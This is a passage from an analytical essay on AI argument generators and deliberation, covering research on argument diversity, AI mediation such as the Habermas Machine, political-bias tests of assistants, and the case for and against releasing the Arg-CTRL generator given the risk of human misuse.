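A vector that was already slightly better at predicting arguments about cost would thus be trained more on those arguments. When Park and colleagues instead averaged the loss over all five vectors, the vectors learned much the same thing and produced identical text about 74% of the time, compared with about 6% under the minimum rule.

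Park and colleagues trained and tested ArgDiver on 907 claims with 11,164 arguments. They measured diversity as the share of words in a claim's five outputs that appeared in only one of them. ArgDiver scored 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the best competitor and 0.16 for a standard generator. But nonsense can also score well, because the measure only counts words. For the claim that people should fear government power over the internet, one of ArgDiver's arguments was "It's conceivable to the wrong hands." Park and colleagues suspected that their vectors had captured differences in sentence structure rather than perspective.

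### Models that choose the same arguments

Current models can write a clear argument on almost any aspect of a question, but when the user leaves the choice to them, they tend to choose the same few aspects. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,381 essays by five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, with human essays on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 contributions to 195 New York Times debates and 448 to 61 Boston Review forums.

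Another model extracted each essay's main argument and identified which ones substantially overlapped. An argument counted as unique if it overlapped with no other in a sample of up to five from the same debate. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the arguments by models given only the question. In the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

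One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop aiming for total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that rigid rule-following in the suburbs is futile because life is messy.

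The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and ordinary people. Editors had invited the human writers, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who will disagree. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which hides any unusual ones it wrote. These choices are unlikely to explain the 62-percentage-point gap, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

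When the researchers told each model to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. A typical model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 73.9%. They covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. Many of the arguments the models added matched none from the human writers, but that does not make them bad arguments, since a panel of five or six people also misses some.

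### Better essays from each person, fewer ideas from the group

Experiments on co-writing have also found some narrowing, so using models only to improve one's own arguments may not avoid the problem. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays either alone or with a model. Those who wrote with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, produced essays that were more alike in vocabulary and content. In an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

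Part of the effect is only stylistic. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that texts vary less in complexity after a model has polished them, which need not remove any arguments from a discussion. More seriously, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people who let a model write for them took a different stance than they might have otherwise. Different models also pushed the human essays they edited in the same direction.

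People may not notice the narrowing, because each of them can benefit from the model's help. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. As an invented example, suppose a hundred residents each know two considerations about the power station, and together they know ten. If they all ask the same model and it gives everyone the same five, each resident knows more than before. But if they then submit only those five, the regulator hears five considerations instead of ten.

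### Does choosing the aspect help?

One test in the experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to this question. They gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and short anonymous biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. They then compared the supporting reasons in essays that shared a main argument.

| Who wrote the essays | Supporting reasons that were unique |
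|---|---|
| People | 41.0% |
| Models given only the question | 9.1% |
| Models asked for variety | 22.9% |
| One model writing for different people (average of five models) | 18.4% |
| Five models writing for the same person | 6.8% |

With the main argument fixed, the models' supporting reasons were therefore much less varied than those in the human essays. People tended to cite a particular case, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, while models more often relied on abstract concepts and unnamed research. These figures come from only 16 debates, because few debates had enough essays with the same main argument.

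An aspect code is more specific, since it sets the consideration itself. Arg-CTRL mentioned the requested aspect in about three-quarters of its sentences, so someone who entered five different aspects would usually get sentences that differed in substance, on five different subjects. But nobody has compared the reasons in such sentences with human ones the way Kim and colleagues did, and their results suggest that two requests for the same aspect would often produce the same stock point.

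Other kinds of control do less to widen the range of arguments. Saha and Srihari say ArgU produces diverse arguments from the same set of facts by varying the stance and the pattern of reasoning. It does not give readers new facts. Describing a speaker in more detail does not reliably help either. On *Habermolt* (2026), a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, agents with longer user profiles did not express more distinctive opinions. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), warns that some adjustments meant to increase diversity may change only the statistics of word choice.

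Aspect control also requires a list of aspects. Someone who asks a model for the list may get only the common ones. Schiller and colleagues took theirs from millions of web sentences, but dropped any aspect with fewer than 15 arguments on one side of a topic, which removes considerations that only one person raises. It would be better to collect considerations from the people affected, and use the generator to write them up and suggest additions.

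Whoever runs the generator must also take care in selecting its output. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including some trained on human preferences. All six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, in 59% to 75% of debates, although one of the comparisons could be due to chance. A system that drafts many arguments and keeps the highest-scoring ones would therefore tend to discard the rare ones.

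### Getting groups to share what they know

Members of a group often know relevant things that they never mention. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which all members get some of the same facts and each also gets facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the best option only if members pool what they know.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups, who had to choose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, some had a human facilitator, some received a single message encouraging them to share information, and the rest had no help. GPT-4o increased how much information the groups shared, mainly by drawing in the least active members.

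In a later experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with a model as facilitator chose the correct candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without one. The odds of a correct decision were 2.7 times as high, but the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 6.3, because each of the two conditions that used a model had only 46 groups. The result is still direct evidence that widening a discussion can improve its outcome, because the task has a right answer and the missing facts came from the members themselves. In real policy debates, the pooled facts are rarely guaranteed to point to one option.

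Facilitation can also change who contributes. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes a study in which Afghan citizens discussed contentious political issues in mixed groups, and adding language models widened the range of ideas that women contributed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that a tool that recommended comments to users increased participation on the participation platform adhocracy+.

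### Drafting a statement for the group

The best-known experiment on AI and deliberation used a model to find what a group has in common. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes this Google DeepMind system, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the UK, 5,734 people took part in its training and testing.

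Each member of a group, typically of five people, privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to run a simulated election, and the members then ranked the leading drafts themselves. They wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements for another vote.

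The researchers compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and offering a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter, but the machine's statements still received higher endorsement after the researchers controlled for length.

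Group members also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of members on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The mediation seems to have caused this convergence, since groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

This narrows the discussion by the measure of diversity. A group split three to two scores 0.97 bits for the diversity of its sides, and a unanimous group scores zero. A group may want this narrowing when it has to make a decision, but a tool built to find agreement is a poor choice while people should still be collecting considerations.

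Minority views did influence the statements. The researchers placed each text on a line between agreement and disagreement, and estimated the weight w in

statement = w × minority opinion + (1 − w) × majority opinion.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 in the revised ones because the system incorporated their criticisms. These weights measure only how far a statement leans towards one side, not how many of the minority's reasons it includes. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those written by people, but no better at including the minority's view.

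Critics object to the aim as well as the method. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation structured towards consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Palomo Hernández (2025) objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system gives humans a secondary role. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it was, and may have misunderstood the design choices behind it.

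In reply to the first objection, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair record without sharing every view in it. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that the designers can change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. This makes the choice of how much influence minorities get visible, but somebody still has to decide.

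A tool can also narrow a discussion by discouraging people from joining. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. Participants answered questions about the idea of such help without seeing any. But if sceptics stay away, the discussion loses their arguments, including those about AI.

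### Rephrasing a message

Some interventions try to make people more willing to hear arguments, without changing the arguments themselves. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three ways to rephrase a message before sending it. One version restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to their view, and one was more polite. People could also send their original words, but they accepted a suggestion two-thirds of the time.

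The partners of those who received suggestions rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without help did. Their willingness to let political opponents express and defend their views rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 in chats long enough for all four planned interventions. Fewer than half of the participants were in chats that long. Policy views changed no more than in the control group, and the researchers found no remaining effect when they contacted people again nearly three months later.

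The suggestions also left the mix of topics unchanged, as Argyle and colleagues intended, so they added no arguments to the conversation. They may have helped people take in more of what was said, but the experiment did not test that. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) offers some support for this possibility. The researchers used a model to vary political messages shown to people in the US and the UK. Messages that gave reasons, kept a civil tone and showed willingness to compromise made high-quality replies 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other viewpoints, again without changing their political attitudes.

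### Even-handed assistants

Many people now encounter political arguments in answers from general AI assistants, without joining any organised discussion. The companies that build these assistants have published tests of whether the assistants treat political sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model the same request from opposing political sides. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

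It also recorded how often an answer acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5. A low figure is not necessarily a fault, since many requests asked for one side's case.

A model's even-handedness score depends partly on what the grader counts as even-handed. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, its grades differed most from the original grader's for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

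For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Bias was low for neutral questions and moderate for charged ones, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models.

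OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all answers, and few users ask politically slanted questions, so it is weak evidence of how often bias appears in political conversations. Both companies have since replaced the models they tested.

Neither test measures diversity. An assistant that gave every user the same two stock arguments for each side could receive a perfect score for even-handedness. When Kim and colleagues asked models for varied essays on yes-or-no questions, 49.6% of the essays supported the proposition, almost exactly the human share of 49.7%, but each model still missed nearly half of the human arguments.

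### Equal space for unequal evidence

If a parent asks an assistant whether the measles vaccine causes autism, an answer with one paragraph for each side could make the question seem open, even if every sentence is true. Large studies have found no link. Asking for more sides can encourage this kind of false balance. For example, if diversity is measured by entropy, an even split between two sides scores 1 bit, while nine paragraphs against one score only 0.47.

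Tests of even-handedness could create a similar pressure. Anthropic's grader checks whether paired answers offer similarly strong evidence, so a model might lose marks for accurately reporting that one side's evidence is weaker. None of OpenAI's five scores measures accuracy. Both companies try to limit the problem by restricting when their rules apply. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist.

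Stating how strong the evidence is for each side works better than giving each side space in proportion to its evidence. Readers do not necessarily judge a case by its length, and even a tenth of the page is far too much for a claim with almost no support. The assistant can mention the suspicion about the vaccine, explain where it came from, and say what the studies found. The answer then covers the argument without making it seem well supported, and a parent who has already heard the claim learns why researchers reject it.

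Factual questions need different treatment from questions of value. An assistant should report the best estimate of how many deaths nuclear power causes. But evidence alone cannot settle whether a town should accept a small risk of a serious accident in return for cleaner air, so an assistant can present both answers fully without misrepresenting anything. Most policy debates contain both kinds of question, and sorting the arguments by aspect makes it easier to tell them apart.

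Someone still has to decide when a factual question is settled, and experts can be wrong. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades before the evidence for it became overwhelming in the 1960s. An assistant can allow for such a reversal by listing a minority claim together with the evidence instead of omitting the claim.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so it treats factual claims and value judgments alike. The extra weight it gave to minorities can protect people whose values differ from the rest of the group's, but it would also protect a minority that was mistaken about a fact. If most members were mistaken, the error could enter the group's statement uncorrected. Citizens' assemblies usually guard against this by hearing from experts before they deliberate. Tessler and colleagues left out this stage in the virtual assembly they ran with 200 people.

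## The case for publishing an argument generator, premise by premise

Schiller and colleagues foresaw that people might misuse Arg-CTRL. In the ethics statement at the end of their 2021 paper, Schiller and colleagues write that someone could generate arguments for only one side to bias a debate, or have bots spread them on social media. They published the model anyway, because they believe that access to such models is, overall, a benefit to society. Their reasons amount to seven premises:

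1. Argument generators were already widely available, and people could misuse argument search engines in the same way.
2. A generator helps people to find counter-arguments, think critically and have more varied discussions.
3. Publishing a generator encourages others to work on detecting malicious use.
4. Arg-CTRL fails on topics outside its training data, so widespread misuse is unlikely.
5. It learned from equal numbers of arguments for and against each topic.
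6. A research-only clause and access control restrict the training data.
7. The ethics committee of the Technical University of Darmstadt approved the work.

Better discussion and better detection are benefits of publishing. The premises about substitutes, topics, balance and restricted data are reasons to expect little harm. The committee's approval is evidence that someone outside the team found the result acceptable.

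Schiller and colleagues posted the preprint on 30 April 2020 without the ethics statement, promising to publish their data and code. The university's record for the trained models, *Weights for Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020), is dated 7 May 2020. The written defence therefore came about a year after the release. Its reasons may still be good, but by then nobody could recall the copies people had downloaded.

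### Substitutes and marginal risk

The premise about existing tools concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. If a campaigner could have produced the same posts with another tool, publishing Arg-CTRL did not add to the harm those posts do.

But the same reasoning applies to the benefit, since a student who could have found the same counter-argument elsewhere gains nothing from the release either. Let B be the good a generator would do if nothing else could replace it, and H the harm. If other tools already provide a share s_B of the good and a share s_H of the harm, publishing the generator adds

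net gain = B × (1 − s_B) − H × (1 − s_H).

The table applies this to invented figures.

| Situation | B | H | Good available elsewhere | Harm available elsewhere | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful tool, no substitute | 100 | 60 | 0% | 0% | +40 |
| Helpful tool, substitute equally good for all uses | 100 | 60 | 90% | 90% | +4 |
| Harmful tool, no substitute | 100 | 150 | 0% | 0% | −50 |
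| Harmful tool, substitute equally good for all uses | 100 | 150 | 90% | 90% | −5 |
| Harmful tool, substitute better for misuse | 100 | 150 | 50% | 90% | +35 |
| Helpful tool, substitute better for good uses | 100 | 60 | 90% | 50% | −20 |

Schiller and colleagues discount the harm of publishing their argument generator because substitutes exist, but they still count the benefit in full. If the substitutes are equally good for all uses, they reduce the benefit of publication as well as the harm, so they can't make a harmful release worthwhile. The premise favours publication only if the substitutes are more useful to people who misuse them than to everyone else.

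In 2021, the argument search engines mentioned in Schiller's paper were probably more useful to a student looking for a counter-argument than to a campaigner posing as 200 residents. A search engine returns sentences that people have already written, which suits the student. In Schiller's tests, sentences retrieved from the training data matched those on debate websites slightly better than the generated ones did. The campaigner needs new wording because investigators can trace copied text.

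Other generators would have given the campaigner a closer substitute. Schiller and colleagues cite one, built from OpenAI's GPT-2, that wrote claims on a given topic. But they also write that they know of no earlier work on explicitly controlling argument generation. If the control was new, they needed to show that it adds little to misuse. They could have made a fair case, since someone who only wants a large volume of posts has little need to choose which aspect of the topic each sentence addresses.

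They also rely on other people's judgement, writing that the ethical impact of the earlier models "has been weighed and deemed justifiable" without saying who weighed it. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, object to this kind of reasoning in discussing a paper on predicting prison terms from Chinese court records. Other researchers had already published similar datasets, but Leins and her co-authors argue that this should never exempt a new one from ethical scrutiny.

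Judging each release by its marginal risk can also justify a series of small steps that together do large harm. If each of 14 releases makes misuse 5% more effective than it was before, every publisher can truthfully say that their own release added little, but misuse ends up almost twice as effective (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98).

The substitutes are far better now than in 2021. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each leading open-weight model, he looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average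 gap since January 2026 at four months. Neither index measures persuasion, but models well below this level can already write a competent case for either side.

Publishing Arg-CTRL today would therefore add almost no harm or public benefit, though researchers would still need it to reproduce the 2021 results.

A system built to persuade could add much more. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors, for example, used a reward model to make a small open model more persuasive. Publishing a similar reward model for the best open-weight models would give campaigners something a general model lacks. The right comparison is with other downloadable models, since a company can close the account of a campaigner who uses its closed model.

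### Benefits to critical thinking and discussion

The evidence for these benefits is mixed. Tailored counter-arguments have corrected false beliefs. But a tool that always argues the opposite side can also mislead people who were right, and models that choose their own arguments tend to choose the same few.

Before a model's published weights can help a student, someone also has to build a tool around them, check its output for errors such as the one about spent fuel rods, and fit the tool into a lesson. A campaigner who wants to fill a comment section has much less to do, because errors that would ruin a lesson may not weaken the campaign.

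The licence widens this gap because the disclaimer on the weights allows their use for research only. Schiller and colleagues suggest that a politician might use the technology to prepare for a debate or a press conference, and a student to write an essay, but neither use is research. If people respect the licence, the public can benefit only indirectly, through what researchers learn.

This indirect benefit is real, though hard to measure. Saha and Srihari built ArgU largely from the sentences collected for Arg-CTRL, which saved them much of the work of gathering arguments. Direct interest in the code seems to have been modest. A copy of the repository's statistics for UKPLab's *Controlling Argument Generation via topic, stance, and aspect* (2020) shows that by April 2023, 29 users had starred it and one had made a public copy to work from. Neither figure counts downloads, so they are weak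 evidence about use, including misuse.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, defend a different kind of release in a similar way. They had people judge which text in each of 2,697 pairs of short texts used more persuasive language. They then trained a model to predict those judgements, and its predictions correlated strongly with them (0.845). Their ethics statement borrows a defence of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, that people can misuse rhetorical skill but that it also helps them recognise the techniques and spot fallacies.

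That defence suits a measuring tool better than a generator. A reader could use the scores to notice that a model had made a text pushier than the original. Pauli and colleagues found this when they told a Llama model that it worked for a tabloid and asked it only to paraphrase. But a propagandist could use the same tool to pick the most persuasive-sounding of ten drafts. It is unclear how much this would help, because the tool scores how persuasive a text sounds, not whether it changes readers' minds.

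### Helping others to build detectors

Schiller and colleagues distinguish detecting false content, whoever wrote it, from detecting machine-written text, whether or not it is true. They encourage both, and would like social networks and news platforms to display both results next to a statement.

Software can now recognise machine-written text very well under some conditions. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether general models could tell from one document whether a human or an AI had written the prose, and which of them had supplied the ideas. On 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2, from 2025, 59%, and the current frontier models 91%. The frontier models matched detectors trained specifically for the task and almost never mistook a human's text for a machine's. One of them, OpenAI's Sol,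 costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for the commercial detector Pangram.

Those documents averaged about 750 words each, judging by the bill of $376 for 1,000 of them and Pangram's price of 5 cents per 100 words. Arg-CTRL generates single sentences, and many social media comments are no longer than that. A shorter text contains less evidence of who wrote it, so the 91% probably doesn't apply to text this short.

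Many other detectors do much worse. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) tested several on 32,000 texts, half of them written by machines. The texts included scientific writing, stories, news and restaurant reviews. The best detector had an AUC of 0.742, which means that if it scored a random machine text and a random human text, it would give the machine text the higher "machine" score 74.2% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

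*C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on Chinese text, including text that people and machines had produced together. It set the detectors that need no training to accuse at most 1% of human writers. On human text that a machine had lightly rewritten, one of them was right 52.5% of the time. If half the texts were human, this means

share of machine texts caught ≈ 2 × 52.5% − 99% = 6%.

A regulator who used such a detector would miss about 94 of every 100 comments produced this way. The regulator could catch more by accepting more false accusations against residents. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts as machine-written. At 8%, a regulator with 1,000 genuine comments would wrongly suspect 80 people. The paper also cites a finding that such errors disproportionately affect non-native English speakers.

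Publishing one generator may do little to improve detection. A detector trained on the output of known models can fail on the next one. In *WaveDetect* (2026), a detector of this type had an average AUC of 0.60 across eleven models, but only 0.44 on texts by MPT, which was not in its training data. A detector trained on Arg-CTRL's sentences would probably have similar trouble with another generator. General-purpose closed models now detect better than open-weight ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro got both answers right for only 63% of the 860 documents.

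Researchers who want to train a detector need samples of a generator's output, which the generator's owner can supply without publishing it. Open weights also let researchers change the settings, produce new text and see whether detection still works, and nobody can withdraw the model halfway through their study. These are good reasons to give detection researchers the weights, but that doesn't require giving them to everyone.

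Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would address only part of the harm that Schiller and colleagues describe. It would expose one person who generated comments for 200 invented residents, but it would also flag a real resident who had used a model to write more clearly. It would miss a person paid to write one-sided arguments and post them under false names.

### Failure outside eight topics

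Schiller and colleagues argue that Arg-CTRL is rather unlikely to be widely used, for example to produce fake news, because it fails on unfamiliar topics. They add that the model fails to produce sentences on the requested aspect in 92% of cases if its training did not explicitly include aspects.

The 92% failure rate comes from a comparison model that the researchers trained without sorting its sentences by aspect, so a campaigner who downloaded the finished model would not face the same rate. The figure suggests that Arg-CTRL would perform poorly on an aspect missing from its training data, though the researchers did not test this directly.

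Arg-CTRL's limit to eight topics prevents less misuse than it seems to, because the eight include abortion, gun control and the death penalty, which people argue about constantly, and a campaign against nuclear power needs only one topic. The limit also reduces the benefit, since a student writing an essay on immigration would get nothing useful from Arg-CTRL.

People could also remove the limit by using the published code to train the model on new topics, though they would first have to collect and label millions of sentences, as Schiller's team did. In 2021 that work probably deterred someone who only wanted to annoy people online, but not a state or a well-funded campaign.

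General models have since made the work unnecessary. *Disruptive Technologies and Open Science* describes how GPT-3, a 2020 model, was turned into a tool for producing disinformation by a program that needed only two functions, one to send instructions to the model and another to read and write files. When asked for a convincing text on why evolution is a hoax, the model supplied a list of reasons. Hu's ARGUS likewise accepts any proposition a user types in. A publisher of a generator like this cannot use the fourth premise.

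### Equal numbers of arguments for and against

Schiller and colleagues balanced the training data to keep Arg-CTRL from favouring a side, but the user still chooses PRO or CON, so a campaigner can generate nothing but CON arguments. Balanced training also makes the model useful to more campaigners, since it can argue either side.

The balance does protect people who don't want to tilt a debate, such as a teacher who asks for both sides. This protection is worth having because writing assistants with a hidden slant have shifted people's views without their noticing. But it is incomplete, because one side's sentences can be better than the other's even when there are equal numbers of each, and the classifier that sorted them put some on the wrong side.

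Balanced training therefore prevents accidental bias, but not the deliberate misuse that Schiller and colleagues describe. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. It defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research products developed without harmful intent, and excludes unintended harms such as the gender bias that translation software picks up from its data. By that definition, balanced training does not address dual use.

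### Restrictions on the data, weights and code

According to the ethics statement, the training data may be used only for research, and people must give their name, email address and purpose to get access to it. The statement doesn't mention restrictions on the weights or the code, although someone who wants to generate arguments needs the weights, not the training data.

In one respect the files' terms cover more than was promised in the statement, and in others they cover less. The terms appear in the records for the weights and for *Training Data for Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020), and in the code repository.

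| What Schiller and colleagues published | Terms of use |
|---|---|
| Weights of both Arg-CTRL models | Research purposes only |
| Training sentences from Common Crawl and Reddit | Research purposes only |
| 5,032 arguments with their aspects marked | No research-only restriction |
| Arguments generated by both models | No research-only restriction |
| Code | BSD 3-clause licence, which allows any use, including commercial use |

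The weights are limited to research use, so this premise is better founded than the statement makes it look. However, neither record's description mentions a requirement to give a name or a purpose.

The exemption for the generated arguments is odd, because a campaigner could post thousands of them on abortion or gun control without running the model or breaking the research-only rule. The rule also doesn't cover the code or the aspect dataset, so someone could use them to gather new sentences from Common Crawl, which is public, and train a generator that Schiller's restrictions would not cover. They would still need software to sort the sentences by stance, but other researchers had already built it.

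A research-only clause also depends on people obeying it. Someone willing to invent 200 residents is unlikely to do so, and Schiller and colleagues would have trouble proving that an anonymous comment came from their model. The clause works better against open commercial misuse. A public relations firm that built a product on Arg-CTRL would risk a lawsuit, and its clients might ask where the model came from. The clause also keeps out schools and newspapers, which are more likely to read and follow the terms.

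### Ethics committees and the researchers' own judgement

The committee in Darmstadt voted in favour of the work. Schiller and colleagues do not report its criteria, its reasons or the date of the vote, so a reader cannot tell whether the committee compared the benefit of publication with the harm of a biased debate.

Such committees often don't make that comparison. According to Kaffee and colleagues, ethical review concentrates on the people who take part in research, and in machine learning it usually covers projects with human annotators or subjects. Arg-CTRL's annotators were crowdworkers who earned $7.60 an hour, and a committee could approve their treatment without considering campaigners. But Schiller and colleagues list the vote among their measures against misuse, which suggests they understood it to cover the release.

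Most projects may not get even a narrow review. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners in language processing between April and June 2022. Of the respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, while 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

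Respondents also rated how vulnerable the tasks they worked on were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Text generation averaged 3.8, and information retrieval, the field that includes search engines, averaged 2.7. This difference is some evidence against the premise that argument search engines are open to the same misuse. However, only 48 of the 256 people who opened the survey completed it, nearly all of them in Europe or North America, and people who worry about misuse were probably more likely to finish.

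A later survey focused on people who work on text generation. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, sent open questions to the mailing list of the field's special interest group in October 2024. The list has 400 to 500 members, and 23 replied. He therefore describes the kinds of answers they gave, seldom says how many people gave each one, and doesn't treat the answers as representative.

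The harms they named include persuasive text that changes people's behaviour for the worse, large-scale disinformation, impersonation, and bots that make it harder to find sincere people online. Their remedies include detectors, watermarks and models that refuse certain requests. Someone also proposed publishing as much as possible so that others can examine the work critically, which is close to Schiller's view. Seven of the 23 thought some topics are ethically or legally out of bounds, and the topics they mentioned included writing persuasive text for manipulation. Van Miltenburg comments that there can be good reasons to study even these topics, with care.

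Two respondents saw no point in asking about negative effects. One compared it to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. People can misuse almost anything, but this doesn't show that every release is equally safe. Unlike a hammer, an argument generator can write 200 different letters under 200 names. Van Miltenburg replies that society pays academics to acquire and share knowledge, so they should ask how their work affects society.

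Leins and colleagues ask who should make these decisions. They give the example of Ron Fouchier, a virologist who made bird flu transmissible between ferrets and had to apply to the Dutch government for an export licence before he could publish. They accept that algorithms are unlikely to be fatal and that no such export controls applied to them at the time, but they think computer scientists should at least know how to assess the ethics of their own work. Kaffee and colleagues point to Koplin (2023), who draws on the life sciences to argue that text generators need the same kind of attention.

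Each possible judge has a weakness. Researchers know their system best, but they gain from publishing it. A university committee is more independent but may not know the technology. Van Miltenburg's respondents also warn that people in industry may have no committee to ask. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, can set conditions for papers at its conferences, but Leins and colleagues doubt that it has the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should try.

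In practice, researchers usually decide for themselves whether to publish, and their statements vary in how much they commit to. In the single-paragraph ethics section for ARGUS, Hu calls for disclosure of AI-generated arguments, for rules against deceptive use, and for more research on detection. He leaves all of these tasks to other people, and his paper links to a public code repository. Five years earlier, Schiller and colleagues went further by restricting some of what they published and seeking an outside opinion.

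Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist of eight questions that researchers could answer before they publish. One is whether people could use the work to manipulate others, for example by spreading disinformation, and another is whether an ethics board reviewed it for dual use and approved it. People plainly could use Arg-CTRL to manipulate others, but the checklist has no rule for what should follow. Leins and colleagues suggest a structured risk assessment for every release of code or a model, with a plan for managing any risks. Schiller and colleagues assessed the risks, but their statement contains no plan for detecting or responding to misuse after publication.

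## Ways to release a generator and limit its misuse

A developer's control over misuse after publication depends on what they published. They can cut off someone who uses a model through a website, but they can't stop someone who has downloaded its weights from running it. The table shows the main options between keeping a generator secret and publishing everything.

| What the developer releases | Misuse it hinders | Benefit it costs | Can the developer reverse it? |
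|---|---|---|---|
| A paper only | Misuse by people who can't rebuild the system from a description | Others can't easily check the results or build on them | No, but everything else is still under the developer's control |
| Training data under a licence | Open misuse by companies and others who obey licences | Schools and newspapers may fall outside the terms | The developer can refuse new copies but can't recall old ones |
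| Access through an interface | Misuse that the developer notices or the model refuses | Researchers can't inspect or alter the model | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Larger versions in stages | Early misuse of the strongest version | Every good use of that version also has to wait | Only the stages still to come |
| Open weights | Only misuse by people without the skill or hardware to run the model | None for users, but the developer can't monitor use | No |

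A developer can see what every user asks for only if people use the generator through the developer's interface. OpenAI and Anthropic caught influence operations this way and closed the accounts those operations used. But honest users lose some privacy too, since a dissident may not want a foreign company to hold drafts of their arguments.

A developer can reverse a release through a hosted interface only while the model's weights stay secret. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

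### GPT-2 in four stages

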